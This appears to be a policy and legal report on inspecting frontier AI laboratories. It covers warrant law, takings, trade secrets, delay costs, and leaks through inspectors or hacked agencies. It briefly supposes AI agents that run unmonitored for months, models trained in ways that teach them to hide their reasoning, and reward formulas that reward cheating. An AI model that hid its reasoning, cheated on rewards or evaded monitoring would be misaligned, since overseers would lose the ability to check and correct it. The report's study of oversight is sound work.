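The White House Accord has influenced companies' behaviour without binding them. OpenAI has said that its November agreements with four evaluators support its commitments under the Accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. A company that dropped its evaluators next year would break a promise but no law. The Federal Trade Commission can act against businesses that deceive the public, so it might act against a company that kept advertising outside assessments after ending them, but probably not against one that announced the change.

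Presidents have for decades had a stronger power on paper. The Defense Production Act, a 1950 law on supplies for national defence, lets them inspect companies' records and premises when necessary to carry out the Act. President Biden used the Act in a 2023 order that required developers to report on their largest training runs. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The inspection power lapses unless Congress renews it. No president is known to have used it to send inspectors into an AI laboratory, and any who tried would have to explain how the visit related to defence supplies.

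Lau and colleagues report that Representative Lori Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which would license private auditors, and may go ahead without her Republican co-author. The new version would add disclosure and audit requirements for AI systems that help build their successors. It would also override only state laws that are less strict, so California could set stricter inspection rules than Congress does.

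Plans for an agency that would conduct its own examinations, such as Representative Gottheimer's, are less advanced. The Legislative Analyst's Office's *Fiscal impact estimate report* (2026) examined one such plan in January, a California citizens' initiative that proposed an independent AI Safety Commission with authority over frontier companies. The November recommendations rely mainly on licensed private evaluators instead.

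### When American officials need a warrant

The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches, and the Supreme Court applies it to workplaces as well as homes. In 1975 a federal safety inspector arrived at an electrical and plumbing business in Pocatello, Idaho. The business had come up in the agency's selection process, and nobody had complained about it. The inspector had no warrant, so the owner turned him away. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978) the court sided with the owner, although the statute had authorised the inspection.

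Under the decision, an agency can still get a warrant without suspecting a violation if it chose the business under a neutral plan, such as visiting a certain share of firms each year. An AI inspectorate could easily write such a plan for six companies. The judge can also issue the warrant without telling the firm in advance.

Officials may not need even that in a "closely regulated" industry, where owners know that inspections come with the business. In *New York v. Burger* (1987), police had searched a Brooklyn junkyard without a warrant and found stolen vehicles. The court allowed the search and set three conditions for others like it:

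- The government must have a substantial interest in regulating the industry.
- Inspections without a warrant must be necessary to the scheme.
- The statute must do the work of a warrant, by telling the owner that inspections will happen and limiting their time, place and scope.

*Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015) narrowed the exception for closely regulated industries. The city required hotels to show police their guest registers on demand and made refusal a crime. The Supreme Court struck the rule down because hotel keepers had no chance to object before a neutral decision-maker without risking punishment. It also declined to treat hotels as closely regulated. It had recognized only four such industries in 45 years (liquor, firearms, mining and junkyards), and it found nothing in running a hotel that posed a clear and significant risk to the public.

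Two older decisions help the argument for inspecting AI companies. In *Donovan v. Dewey* (1981), which concerned mines, the Supreme Court rejected the idea that only industries with a long history of regulation can qualify. It gave nuclear power as an example of a new and dangerous industry that such a rule would wrongly protect. In *Balelo v. Baldrige* (1984), the federal appeals court that covers California upheld a rule placing government observers on tuna boats for whole voyages to record how many porpoises the nets killed. *Balelo* is probably the closest precedent for resident inspectors, but it predates both *Burger* and *Patel*, and a court might read it narrowly now.

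### Whether access takes the company's property

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay for private property it takes for public use. *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021) concerned a California regulation that let union organisers onto farms for up to three hours a day, 120 days a year. The Supreme Court held that this was a taking, even though the organisers came and went, because the regulation gave outsiders a right to enter and so removed the owner's right to keep them out.

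Read alone, that would threaten every inspection law in the country, so the court explained why it does not. An owner never had a right to exclude an official making a reasonable search. When the government grants a licence or permit, it can also require access for reasonable health and safety inspections, if the access is related and roughly proportionate to the risk. The court's examples included inspections of nuclear material.

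### A statute that puts two officials in a laboratory

Suppose Congress forbids anyone to train a model above some threshold of computing power without a federal licence. Each licence holder must give two officials a free office and staff badges. The officials may enter any room, open any record and question any employee at any hour. A company that refuses pays $1 million a day and can lose its licence. These terms resemble those for nuclear plants, but they give officials a wider right to see records.

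The company would argue first that this is a search without a warrant. The government could reply that the company agreed to it by taking the licence, but courts do not let officials make a permit conditional on giving up every constitutional right, so the government would do better to show that the industry is closely regulated.

The government would have a strong case on risk to the public, partly because chief executives have described the dangers themselves. Its case would be weaker on the history of regulation, which would be new. If Congress created the licence and the warrantless inspections in the same statute, the company could object that, by that reasoning, any industry becomes closely regulated as soon as Congress wants to search it. *Donovan v. Dewey* is a good answer to that objection, but in *Patel* the court worried that the exception would swallow the rule. Nobody can say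 with much confidence how the present court would rule. The government's position would improve after some years of licensing, testing and incident reports.

Even in a closely regulated industry, inspections must be limited in time, place and scope. The statute as written is legally vulnerable because it lets officials open any record at any hour, without any of these limits. Wills's argument for supervision depends on officials choosing for themselves what to examine, but the third condition in *Burger* restricts that discretion, so the two can be reconciled only in part.

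A carefully drafted statute could let officials enter the areas where staff train, test and monitor models, and inspect a listed set of records there, including alarms, training logs and logs of internal use. For anything else, officials would have to issue a written demand. The company could challenge the demand before a judge without paying the daily fine in the meantime, but would have to preserve the material until the judge decided. This arrangement would meet the objection in *Patel*, and judges generally uphold such demands if the records are relevant to a lawful inquiry and the request is reasonably specific.

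Going before a judge delays an inspection. A two-week delay would do little harm to an inquiry into last month's logs, but it could matter a great deal during a training run that seems to be teaching a model to hide its reasoning. Officials can act without a warrant in an emergency, but an inspector who has only a suspicion may not be able to show that the situation is an emergency.

The other way to repair the statute is to require a warrant. Judges usually grant warrants for an inspection at a reasonable time, after which the inspector leaves. It is an open question whether a warrant could cover an inspector's daily presence for a year.

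The property claim probably would not keep the officials out. Access for safety inspections as a condition of a licence is close to what *Cedar Point* allows. The company could answer that running its own computers is an ordinary use of property, not a benefit the government grants, and that an official stationed there permanently is an occupant, not an inspector. The court has not settled either point. The free office is the part most vulnerable to challenge, because an older case, *Loretto v. Teleprompter Manhattan CATV Corp.* (1982), treats even a tiny permanent occupation as a taking. Congress can address that by paying rent, which would cost $20,000 a year for a 200-square-foot room at an assumed annual rate of $100 per square foot. Courts also rarely block a taking if the owner can claim compensation afterwards. A claim for lost trade secrets could be far larger and raises separate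 legal questions.

An engineer also has the right to decline to answer officials' questions if the answers might expose him to prosecution, although a corporation cannot refuse to produce records on the ground that they would incriminate it. Officials who want candid answers may have to tell employees in advance how they will use what they hear.

A state that passed the same statute would face additional challenges. Wiblin expects companies to claim that California is regulating beyond its borders, that disclosure rules violate free speech, and that an order to shut down a model denies them due process. The speech claim is stronger against a duty to publish opinions about risk than against a confidential inspection. In 2024 the federal appeals court for California found that a state law probably violated the First Amendment by requiring social media companies to report how they define and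 handle categories such as hate speech.

The Fourth Amendment might still apply if licensed private evaluators replaced the officials. In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), the Supreme Court applied it to drug tests by private railways because federal rules had encouraged the testing. An evaluator whose presence is required by statute would even more plainly be acting for the government. The arrangements of 2026 don't raise this problem because the companies consent by inviting evaluators in under contract.

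Congress would also need to say who pays the inspectors. In *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), herring fishermen objected to paying up to $710 a day for observers that federal officials required them to carry. The statute did not clearly provide for the charge. The Supreme Court used the case to end judicial deference to an agency's reading of an ambiguous law, so an AI inspectorate could not count on judges to resolve ambiguities in its favour.

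## What firms stand to lose: trade secrets, legal exposure and time

AI companies that object to inspection mostly cite trade secrets. American law protects those secrets fairly well once officials have them, with some gaps. By rough estimates, a company could lose more money from releasing a model late than from an inspector's leak.

### Why companies keep training methods secret

A trade secret is information that a business uses and takes care to keep private, and that gives it an advantage over competitors who lack it. The definition the U.S. Supreme Court used in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) covers compilations of information as well as formulas, so a well-chosen list of data sources can qualify. Owners lose their right to a secret if they tell it to someone who has no duty to keep it, and they cannot claim information that the whole industry already knows.

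To get a patent, an inventor must publish how the invention works, in return for roughly 20 years of exclusive use. This usually suits training methods poorly. Rivals could read the patent and use the method in their own data centres, where the owner would struggle to detect it, and the method might be out of date before the patent office granted the patent. American courts also refuse patents on abstract ideas, so many mathematical improvements may not qualify. A trade secret can last indefinitely, but it does not protect against a rival who discovers the same method independently.

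A company can keep a trade secret even when anyone can buy its product. The First Circuit's *Philip Morris, Incorporated v. Reilly* (2002) records that tobacco companies let only a few people see the whole formula for a brand and had suppliers disguise their packages. Rivals could work out a cigarette's chemical composition but could not derive the recipe from it. AI companies are in a similar position, since a rival can query a released model extensively and still not know how its developer trained it.

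### What an inspector cannot hand back

Charnock and colleagues distinguish explicit knowledge, such as a company's research strategy, from tacit knowledge, such as how its engineers improve an agent's performance. A company can protect explicit knowledge by controlling documents and devices, but it can't take back the tacit knowledge an inspector has absorbed by watching people work.

Suppose an inspector sits in on meetings where a team gives up on a training technique after three months of failed experiments. Two years later he joins a rival, whose engineers propose the same technique, and he talks them out of it. The rival saves three months, although the inspector copied nothing and may not realise he has passed on a secret. A court would have trouble telling this apart from the use of general experience, which people are allowed to take with them when they change jobs.

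However, an observer probably learns more about which problems worry a team than about how to solve them, because much of an engineer's skill comes from doing the work.

### What happens to a secret in an agency's files

The U.S. Code's *Trade Secrets Act* makes it a crime for federal officials to disclose trade secrets they learn through their work, unless the law authorises the disclosure. Offenders face a fine, up to a year in prison and the loss of their jobs. Prosecutors must prove that the official knew the information was confidential, according to the Department of Justice's *Protection Of Government Property*. Prosecutions were already rare in 1996, according to Nextgov's *What is the Trade Secrets Act?*, which could mean either that officials rarely disclose trade secrets or that those who do are not pursued.

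The Act has gaps that matter for AI. It does not cover state officials or most private contractors, so it would do little to deter leaks by an evaluator licensed by California. It applies to a person "being an officer or employee", and it is doubtful whether that includes an inspector who resigns before talking. The company could still sue the inspector under ordinary trade-secret law. Congress could also write a broader crime into an inspection statute, as it did in the pesticide law at issue in *Monsanto*, which punishes contractors as well as officials.

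Agencies also receive requests for their records under the Freedom of Information Act. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), a South Dakota newspaper had asked for the yearly food-stamp sales of individual shops. The trial judge ordered the figures released because she expected the harm to the shops to be real but not substantial. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed the decision, holding that business information is exempt at least when its owner actually keeps it private and the government has promised to do the same. An AI company that handed over logs on those terms would not have to prove that releasing them would harm it.

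The court left open whether the exemption applies without a promise, so companies would want such a promise written into any inspection statute. The exemption also covers only information that an agency obtains from someone else, so it gives less protection to an inspector's own conclusion that a company's monitoring is poor. Companies also cannot count on the agency to defend their secrets in court. The Agriculture Department chose not to appeal after losing at trial, and a grocers' association took over the case.

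### When the government has to pay

Monsanto spent more than $23.6 million on the safety data it submitted to register its pesticides. Federal law let the Environmental Protection Agency publish much of the data and use some of it to assess rivals' products. The U.S. Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property under the Fifth Amendment, so the government may owe compensation for destroying them. Whether the government owed Monsanto anything depended on what the law promised when the company submitted each piece of data.

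| When Monsanto submitted the data | Rule on safety data at the time | Could disclosure be a taking? |
|---|---|---|
| Before 22 October 1972 | No rule on disclosure | No |
| 22 October 1972 to 30 September 1978 | The agency had to keep designated trade secrets confidential and could not use them for a rival's application | Yes, unless Monsanto received fair compensation |
| From 1 October 1978 | The agency could publish most of it, and use it for rivals' applications under set conditions | No |

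Congress could therefore tell AI companies in advance what officials may disclose, and the government would probably owe nothing for disclosing material submitted after that. If the government promised secrecy and then broke the promise, it could owe a great deal. But the company normally couldn't block the disclosure and would have to sue for money later. That would be little help to a company that had already lost its lead and had to persuade a judge what the lead was worth.

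The companies fared better in *Philip Morris*. In 1996 Massachusetts required tobacco companies to list every brand's ingredients in order of quantity, and allowed the state to publish a list if doing so "could" reduce risks to health. The appeals court blocked the law with an injunction rather than awarding the companies money, though its three judges split three ways (Holland & Knight 2004). In the lead opinion, Judge Juan Torruella wrote that the state was destroying extremely valuable secrets for a speculative gain. He distinguished *Monsanto* because Monsanto had received a valuable benefit for its data, a registration with some exclusive rights, whereas Massachusetts offered only permission to sell a legal product.

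Lawyers could argue either way about a federal licence to train frontier models. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), a case about raisins, the Supreme Court described what Monsanto had received as a licence to sell dangerous chemicals. The government would argue that frontier models are more like Monsanto's pesticides than like raisins.

The tobacco companies were already giving Texas nearly the same lists without complaint, because Texas kept trade secrets confidential. They objected to publication. An official who reads a trade secret under a duty of confidence does not destroy it, so ordinary inspection is much easier to defend than a law that makes the same information public.

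The main AI case so far also concerns publication. California's AB 2013 requires developers to post a summary of their training data. xAI sued in December 2025, claiming that the types of data it uses, the number of tokens and any sources beyond the general internet are trade secrets, according to Mondaq's *XAI Challenges California's Training Data Transparency Act*. Brittain (2026) reported that a federal judge refused in March to suspend the law because xAI had not shown that it was likely to win. The ruling is not final, and IAPP's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) predicts much more litigation, including an appeal.

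### What a two-month lead is worth

Suppose a company is two months ahead of its nearest rival and each month of that lead is worth $1 billion in profit. If inspection adds a 1 per cent chance each year that the rival learns enough to catch up, the expected cost is

0.01 × 2 × $1 billion = $20 million a year.

All three figures are invented. The calculation multiplies them, so doubling any one doubles the result. But some are more uncertain than others, and the table shows the result when each varies over a range that seems plausible while the other two stay fixed.

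| Input | Range | Expected cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the lead | 1 to 4 months | $10 million to $40 million |
| Value of each month | $0.5 billion to $2 billion | $10 million to $40 million |
| Added yearly chance of loss | 0.01% to 10% | $200,000 to $200 million |

The cost of inspection to a company depends far more on how likely its secrets are to leak than on how valuable they are. The value is easier to establish, and nobody has measured the likelihood, which depends on what inspectors can see, what they can take away and where they can work next. The terms of inspection can change all three.

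The calculation should include only the losses that inspection adds. If the rival already has a 30 per cent chance each year of learning the secret from departing staff, a leak from an inspector adds to the loss only in the other 70 per cent of years, and the cost falls to $14 million. It falls further if the leak comes late, because a rival who learns the secret halfway through the lead gains only one month.

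The expected loss of $20 million is too low a figure for other reasons. A company short of cash might pay much more than that to avoid a 1 per cent chance of losing $2 billion. The figure also leaves out harm to everyone else, which could be far larger than the company's own loss if a foreign state stole the weights. If the secret only goes to a competitor, though, prices may fall, and customers would then gain part of what the first company loses.

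### Employees already carry secrets to rivals

California, where many of these companies are based, does not enforce most contracts that stop employees from joining a competitor. When staff leave, their old employer may struggle to prove that they took anything. Law360's *Judge Tosses XAI Trade Secret Case Against OpenAI* reports that a federal judge dismissed xAI's suit over its former employees, without letting it amend the complaint again, because xAI had not plausibly alleged that OpenAI knowingly obtained or used its confidential information.

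This weakens the secrecy argument, because companies already leak so much knowledge that a few inspectors would add little. Suppose a company has 1,000 technical staff and loses 5 per cent of them, or 50 people, to rivals each year. Six evaluators who changed jobs at the same rate would add about one person every three years. But the xAI ruling also helps explain why companies worry about access. If the courts can do so little once knowledge has left, it makes sense to limit who gets it.

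Charnock and colleagues suggest a cooling-off period during which an evaluator may not work for the developer's competitors. They argue that evaluators under strong restrictions could in some respects be less of a risk than employees, who may be free to move straight to a rival. That seems right, but the banking precedent they cite fits poorly. It bars certain senior examiners from taking paid work for a year from the institutions they examined, which protects the examiner's independence more than the bank's secrets. An AI company would want a rule that stops evaluators from joining its rivals. California is hostile to contracts of this kind and might not enforce a private evaluator's promise, so the rule may have to come from a statute.

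Counting people also leaves out how much each one knows. Most employees see only their own part of the work, while an evaluator may see how several parts fit together. An evaluator may also visit several laboratories, whereas an engineer who changes jobs usually takes one company's secrets to one rival. Reuters reported that the companies have discussed stopping evaluators embedded at one laboratory from working at another at the same time. That would reduce the risk, but evaluators would lose the comparisons between companies that make an experienced evaluator useful.

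### What delay costs

Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, argues in Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done* that delaying a frontier model's release is expensive for its developer. The model costs an enormous amount to train, and the developer recoups a significant share of that in the few months after release. Rivals then catch up and profit margins shrink, so each week of delay shortens the most profitable period.

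Ball wrote this in June 2026 about government control of releases, not about inspectors. The administration had withdrawn public access to Anthropic's Fable and apparently asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of American companies. Ball's main complaint was that nobody, including officials, knew what a company had to do to get approval. He also thinks delay can hurt safety, because developers improve a model's safeguards by seeing how the public uses it.

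On the invented figures above, a month's lead is worth $1 billion, so a week is worth about $230 million. If inspection delayed one release a year by a week, it would cost the company more than 11 times the expected $20 million loss from leaks. The companies' complaint about time may therefore be stronger than their complaint about secrets.

An inspection delay hurts a company less if its rivals have to wait too. Suppose a model normally has 20 weeks before a rival's next model replaces it. With a two-week delay, the company loses a tenth of that time if the rival keeps to its schedule, but if the rule also delays the rival by two weeks, the company still gets its 20 weeks, only later. A competitor in China would not have to wait, though, and neither would an American company that found a way around the rule.

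Inspection also need not delay a release. A reviewer who first sees a model after training needs time to test it, but one who has followed the training can do much of that work earlier. The greater danger to the schedule is an official who can stop a release and has no deadline for deciding. Ball himself wants outside auditors to have extensive access to the laboratories. He wants the government to license private firms to check each company's safety practices as a whole, instead of making officials approve each model. He had an interest in the question, since he was about to join OpenAI and was affiliated with Fathom, an organisation that calls such auditors "independent verification organizations".

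Staff time is a smaller loss. Evaluators need vetting, secure devices and sometimes an escort, which takes time from engineers, lawyers and managers. If 200 engineers each spent an hour a week answering questions, the company would lose the equivalent of five full-time engineers. A company of this size could manage that, though it would be harder if most of the questions went to the few people who understand the monitoring. Charnock and colleagues point out that much of this work resembles the routine for new employees, and that the results could help a company write the reports on internal use that California already requires. OpenAI said that the Hugging Face incident had brought it "great cost and delays to frontier research", so an inspector who prevented one such incident could save the company far more than the staff time he took up.

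### Findings that plaintiffs can obtain

In 2019 a hacker took data on about 100 million Americans from the bank Capital One. A security consultant investigated the breach, and customers who were suing the bank asked for the consultant's report. Capital One argued that the report was protected because it was prepared for the lawsuits. The court decided that the bank would have commissioned much the same report without the lawsuits, and ordered the bank to hand it over. Charnock and colleagues use the case to warn AI companies that people suing them may be able to get an evaluator's findings.

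A routine inspection report would be even harder to protect, because nobody could plausibly claim to have written it for a lawsuit. California's attorney general, who is suing OpenAI over attacks by its agents, would want any earlier report that found gaps in the monitoring. Such a report can also prove what a company knew and when. This helps the company's defence if it fixed the problem quickly, but a company that ignored the warning may be in more trouble than if there had been no inspection.

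Evidence created by an inspection can hurt the company in court, but this doesn't always hurt the public, since some plaintiffs have good claims and need the evidence. The public loses if the threat of lawsuits makes companies stop looking for problems. Voluntary inspection makes this worse, as Charnock and colleagues note, because companies that invite evaluators take on legal risk that the others avoid. If every frontier developer had to accept inspection, none could avoid creating evidence by refusing.

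Congress could also limit how lawyers use the findings. In a suit for damages after an air crash, lawyers may not use the National Transportation Safety Board's official accident report as evidence, but they can use the facts its investigators gathered. A similar rule for AI would let inspectors write frankly without hiding the facts from people who had been harmed.

An embarrassing finding could cost a company money even without a lawsuit. Reuters reported that the companies are seeking trillion-dollar valuations ahead of possible share sales, and an outsider's finding that a company's agents had run unmonitored for months could frighten investors. The company would then have a strong reason to describe the finding as a trade secret, even though it had lost no invention.

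### How to tell a secret from an embarrassment

Pesticide makers and the government argued for years over the same problem. In the 1970s the Environmental Protection Agency wanted to limit trade secret protection mainly to formulas and manufacturing processes. The companies persuaded several courts that health and safety tests could be trade secrets too. Their concern was reasonable, because a rival could use the tests to register its own product without paying for new ones. But the tests also showed whether a pesticide was dangerous. In 1978 Congress opened the safety data to the public and kept manufacturing processes confidential, unless disclosure was necessary to prevent an unreasonable risk to health or the environment.

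That rule is a sensible starting point for AI, but it sorts information by type, and a training method is both a manufacturing process and evidence about safety. A better test is what a rival could do with a particular piece of information. Suppose an inspector finds that a company's monitors missed 5 per cent of its agents' activity for two months. That figure would not help anyone build a better model. Knowing which 5 per cent could help an attacker, so the company has a good reason to withhold that detail until it has closed the gap, and a much weaker one afterwards.

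A reward formula that makes a model better at programming is different, because a rival could copy it and save money. If the formula also rewarded cheating, the inspector can report that without publishing the formula. Torruella suggested that a state could similarly name the harmful ingredients in cigarettes and keep the rest of the recipe secret. Minnesota already did this for five substances, including arsenic and lead. If a company objects even to a report that omits the formula, it is probably protecting its reputation.

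An outsider can also assess a trade secret claim by looking at how the company treated the information before it became awkward. A test result that managers sent to hundreds of employees and several investors was not closely guarded. A company that advertises how much of its agents' activity it monitors can't credibly call the same figure a trade secret once it gets worse.

LawAI, a legal research institute, notes that Anthropic and OpenAI had already published the kind of training-data summary that xAI says would destroy its trade secrets. This weakens xAI's claim but doesn't disprove it. California requires only a "high-level" summary and doesn't explain how much detail that means, so xAI may have feared having to publish more than its rivals did.

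None of these checks is much use to a reader who sees only the redacted version of a report. Someone independent of the company has to compare it with the full text. In a lawsuit, a judge can do that in private. In an inspection under contract, usually only the evaluator and the company have seen both versions, and the evaluator may want the company to invite them back.

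## How secrets can escape through inspectors: spies, hacked agencies and leaks

An inspector can give away a company's secrets by spying for a foreign state, taking them to a later employer or leaking them on principle. Hackers can also steal them from the inspector's agency. Outsiders have worked inside AI laboratories for only a few months, so the evidence comes from banks, a tax office, arms inspection and ordinary espionage. It suggests that an agency's files may be a greater danger than its inspectors.

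### An inspector who works for a foreign service

A foreign intelligence service that wants a company's training methods needs someone who has seen them and can explain them. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) point out in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a study by the research organisation RAND, that a company can keep its model weights on a few guarded servers, but its ideas are also in documents, chat channels and people's heads, and some could be explained in a short conversation. The study lists 44 ways to steal such ideas. The specialists it consulted worried most about human sources, including staff whom a spy bribes, blackmails or wins over to a cause, and staff who talk too freely at conferences.

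A patient intelligence service can also train its own candidate and have that person apply for a job. A new inspectorate would be an attractive target because it would need to quickly hire people who understand frontier models, on government pay, and might then send them into several companies.

Governments can vet officials more thoroughly than most companies vet engineers, and a company can watch an inspector more closely than it watches its own staff. Charnock and colleagues suggest supervising evaluators, keeping them away from operations unrelated to the assessment and limiting what they take off site. But vetting sometimes fails. RAND's examples of recruited insiders include Ana Montes, an analyst at the US Defense Intelligence Agency who spied for Cuba out of political conviction, and Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent who sold secrets to Moscow. Both had security clearances, and each went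 uncaught for more than 15 years.

The best-documented theft from an AI developer was committed by an employee, not an inspector. In May 2022 Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, began copying confidential files about the chips and software in the company's AI data centres. He pasted the text into a notes application on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDF files and uploaded them to a personal account. Google did not notice for more than a year, and prosecutors counted over 1,000 files. Meanwhile a Chinese start-up offered Ding a post as chief technology officer, and he founded another company. While he was in China, a colleague scanned his badge at an American office so that he would appear to be at work. In January 2026 a jury convicted him of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets.

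Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite Ding's indictment as an example of the risk from former employees, but he did the copying while Google still employed him. An engineer's job requires a laptop with access to many documents. An inspector's often doesn't, so a company can give him a screen in a supervised room and check what leaves the room. He would then have to rely on his memory, and he could remember a clever idea but not a set of weights.

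### What 20 more people add to the risk

Suppose that each person with access has a 0.05 per cent chance each year of passing secrets to a foreign service, willingly or not. If n people have access and the risks are independent, the chance that at least one does so in a given year is 1 − (1 − 0.0005)ⁿ. The table adds 20 inspectors to a large group of insiders and to a small one. The last column assumes that inspectors are ten times as likely as employees to pass on secrets. All the inputs are invented.

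| Insiders who already have access | No inspectors | 20 inspectors, same risk as employees | 20 inspectors, ten times the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 39.4% | 40.0% | 45.1% |
| 30 | 1.5% | 2.5% | 10.9% |

If the inspectors are as likely as employees to become spies, about one of them would do so per century, however many people already have access. That adds little to the already large risk at a company with 1,000 insiders, but it raises the risk to a secret that only 30 people know by about two-thirds.

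So the espionage objection is weak for anything a company already shows to most of its technical staff, such as its internal chat channels or ordinary training tools. It is much stronger for weights and an unreleased architecture, provided the company really does restrict access to them. RAND (2024) urged companies to give fewer people authorised access to weights and to keep all copies on a limited number of monitored systems. A company that follows this advice moves from the first row of the table towards the second. Inspectors then make up a larger share of its remaining risk, which strengthens its case for restricting them.

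An inspector might be ten times as risky because he is worth more to a spy. If six companies each have their own team of 20, the chance that at least one of the 120 inspectors becomes a spy is 5.8 per cent a year, and he would expose one company. If a single team of 20 covers all six, the chance falls to 1 per cent, but a spy on that team would expose all of them. On average, the same number of companies lose secrets either way. The shared team is probably worse, though, since a foreign service would put far more effort into recruiting someone on it. But keeping the teams apart also has a drawback, because comparing plants led to the discovery of the hole at Davis-Besse.

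The formula also treats recruitments as unrelated. One careless vetting office could let in several spies at once.

### Copies in an agency's files

When inspectors send a company's documents back to their agency, the company cannot protect those copies. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues treat access to less secure copies as a separate method of attack, one that played a part in breaches at the US Department of Veterans Affairs, Uber and Heathrow Airport. An agency that supervised every frontier developer would be an especially good target, because a single break-in could yield documents from all of them, along with the inspectors' notes on weaknesses in each one's security.

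In February 2025 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, found that someone had been using an administrator's account to get into staff email. Bloomberg reported that the intruders had been reading the email of about 100 officials since mid-2023 and had access to some 150,000 messages. In April the agency told Congress that the messages contained highly sensitive information about the financial condition of banks. It did not say at the time who was responsible.

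Bloomberg reported that JPMorgan Chase and BNY responded by sending the agency less information electronically. A bank can't do that for long, because the law entitles its supervisor to the information. An AI company with a voluntary agreement could stop sharing information altogether, so one serious breach might end inspection as well as expose the files.

The risk of hackers stealing the agency's files does not depend on how many inspectors there are or how loyal they are. If the agency has a 3 per cent chance each year of losing its files this way, the total risk for the secret that 30 insiders and 20 inspectors know rises from 2.5 to 5.4 per cent. The agency's copy therefore adds almost three times as much risk as the inspectors do. The risk lasts as long as the agency keeps the file, and a 3 per cent annual risk adds up to 14 per cent over five years.

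The simplest precaution is for inspectors to read sensitive documents at the company and leave them there. The agency would keep only its own conclusions and a list of what its inspectors had read. It could also keep a cryptographic hash of each file, a short code calculated from the contents that does not reveal them, to check later whether the company had altered the file. Keeping secrets out of the agency's files is a better argument for placing inspectors on site than several of the more popular ones. However, leaving documents at the companies makes the agency's work harder, because officials cannot easily compare documents held in different places and would need copies of some of them to take a company to court. Inspectors would also have to be careful about what they emailed one another, since the intruders at the bank regulator found what they were after in emails.

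### An inspector who changes jobs

An inspector who joins a competitor may use what he remembers simply to do well in his new job. This is harder to trace than the use of documents, and little except a cooling-off period would prevent it.

Rohit Bansal was a bank examiner at the New York Fed before he joined Goldman Sachs in July 2014 to advise banks. A former colleague still at the Fed gave him confidential supervisory papers, and Bansal used some of them in work for a client. Goldman discovered this within a few months, reported it to regulators and dismissed him. Both men pleaded guilty to misdemeanours and received probation and small fines. Goldman paid $50 million to New York State's financial regulator in 2015 and $36.3 million to the Federal Reserve in 2016.

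Bansal's case shows a weakness in relying on cooling-off periods. Even if he had waited a year before joining Goldman, he could still have asked his friend for the papers. An AI inspectorate would need to restrict and log access to its files, including access by staff with no plans to leave.

The penalties also fell mostly on the firm that received the papers. That is probably right, because a company that could lose tens of millions of dollars has good reason to ask a new recruit where his information came from. The dismissal of xAI's suit against OpenAI suggests that AI companies now have less reason to ask. A statute could make a company liable if it failed to take reasonable care with former inspectors. It should also reduce the penalty for companies that report a problem themselves, or they will be tempted to keep quiet. An inspector who hopes to work for a company can also become lenient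 towards it, which is a different problem.

### A leak on principle

Some people leak secrets because they think the public should know them. AI inspection may attract more of these people than bank inspection does, because many of those who understand frontier models well enough to inspect them also believe that the companies are putting everyone in danger. An inspector who found that a company's AI agents had run unmonitored for months, and whose agency did nothing, might well call a journalist.

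Charles Littlejohn was a contractor at the Internal Revenue Service, the American tax agency. According to prosecutors, he sought the job to get Donald Trump's tax returns, which he gave to *The New York Times*. He later gave ProPublica the tax records of thousands of wealthy Americans. He made his searches broad to hide whom he was looking for, and avoided the controls on large downloads by uploading the data to a private website. In January 2024 a judge sentenced him to five years in prison, the maximum for the offence.

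The threat of prison may not deter an inspector who thinks a leak would prevent a catastrophe. Giving him somewhere else to take his concerns may work better, and RAND recommends protection for whistleblowers even at its second-lowest level of security. Publishing the inspectors' findings would also help, because inspectors have less reason to leak what will come out anyway. Companies that insist on keeping findings confidential may therefore make leaks more likely.

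A principled leaker also usually wants to publish evidence of misconduct, which embarrasses the company without helping its rivals. A bulk leak is worse because it exposes unrelated material. Littlejohn took the records of thousands of people who had nothing to do with his original target, and a leaker with an AI company's logs could similarly release training methods that he had not bothered to remove.

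Politicians can make secrets public without a leak. The exemption that protects trade secrets from ordinary requests for government records does not allow an agency to withhold them from Congress, and the Constitution protects members from prosecution for what they say in debate. Wiblin, writing for 80,000 Hours, wants Congress to make company staff answer questions under oath. One of his questions is what experiments OpenAI ran to check whether "looped transformers", an architecture that runs information through the same layers repeatedly, make its models harder to monitor. The answer would matter for safety, but rivals could also learn a good deal about the design from it. Companies might reasonably worry more about a televised hearing than about a single inspector who leaks for reasons of conscience.

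### Security that may already be failing

Supporters of inspection reply that the companies' security is so weak that a few inspectors would add little risk, and that good inspectors could improve it. Both claims have some support.

RAND grades the protection of model weights on five levels. A company at level three can probably stop organised criminals and insiders. One at level four can probably stop most ordinary operations by leading state services, which RAND imagines as about 100 experienced people working for a year with $10 million. In December 2026 the *Financial Times* reported assessments that put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below level three. Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers* notes that the report relied on two people familiar with the matter and that Reuters could not verify it. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic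 Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026), Anthropic had already acknowledged in its August risk report that its security was insufficient against sophisticated insiders and advanced state hackers, and said that no leading developer had reached the required level.

A rival can also get part of what it wants without stealing anything, through distillation, which means training a new model on the outputs of a better one. A White House memorandum of April 2026, quoted in CNAS (2026), found that foreign entities, mainly in China, were distilling American models in "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns". RAND's *Countering Model Distillation* (2026) says technical defences alone are unlikely to stop them. Distillation does not give the rival the original model's weights or training code, which a spy could obtain.

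None of this proves that thieves have taken the weights of a leading model. ynet's *חשש בארה"ב* notes that the *Financial Times* report gave no evidence that Chinese hackers had succeeded. Wiblin calls it "entirely possible" that China is stealing weights, but he gives no evidence either. TIME's *Exclusive Report*, from April 2025, described one theft of intellectual property from an American company's AI data centre, based on an account from two consultants who did not name the company.

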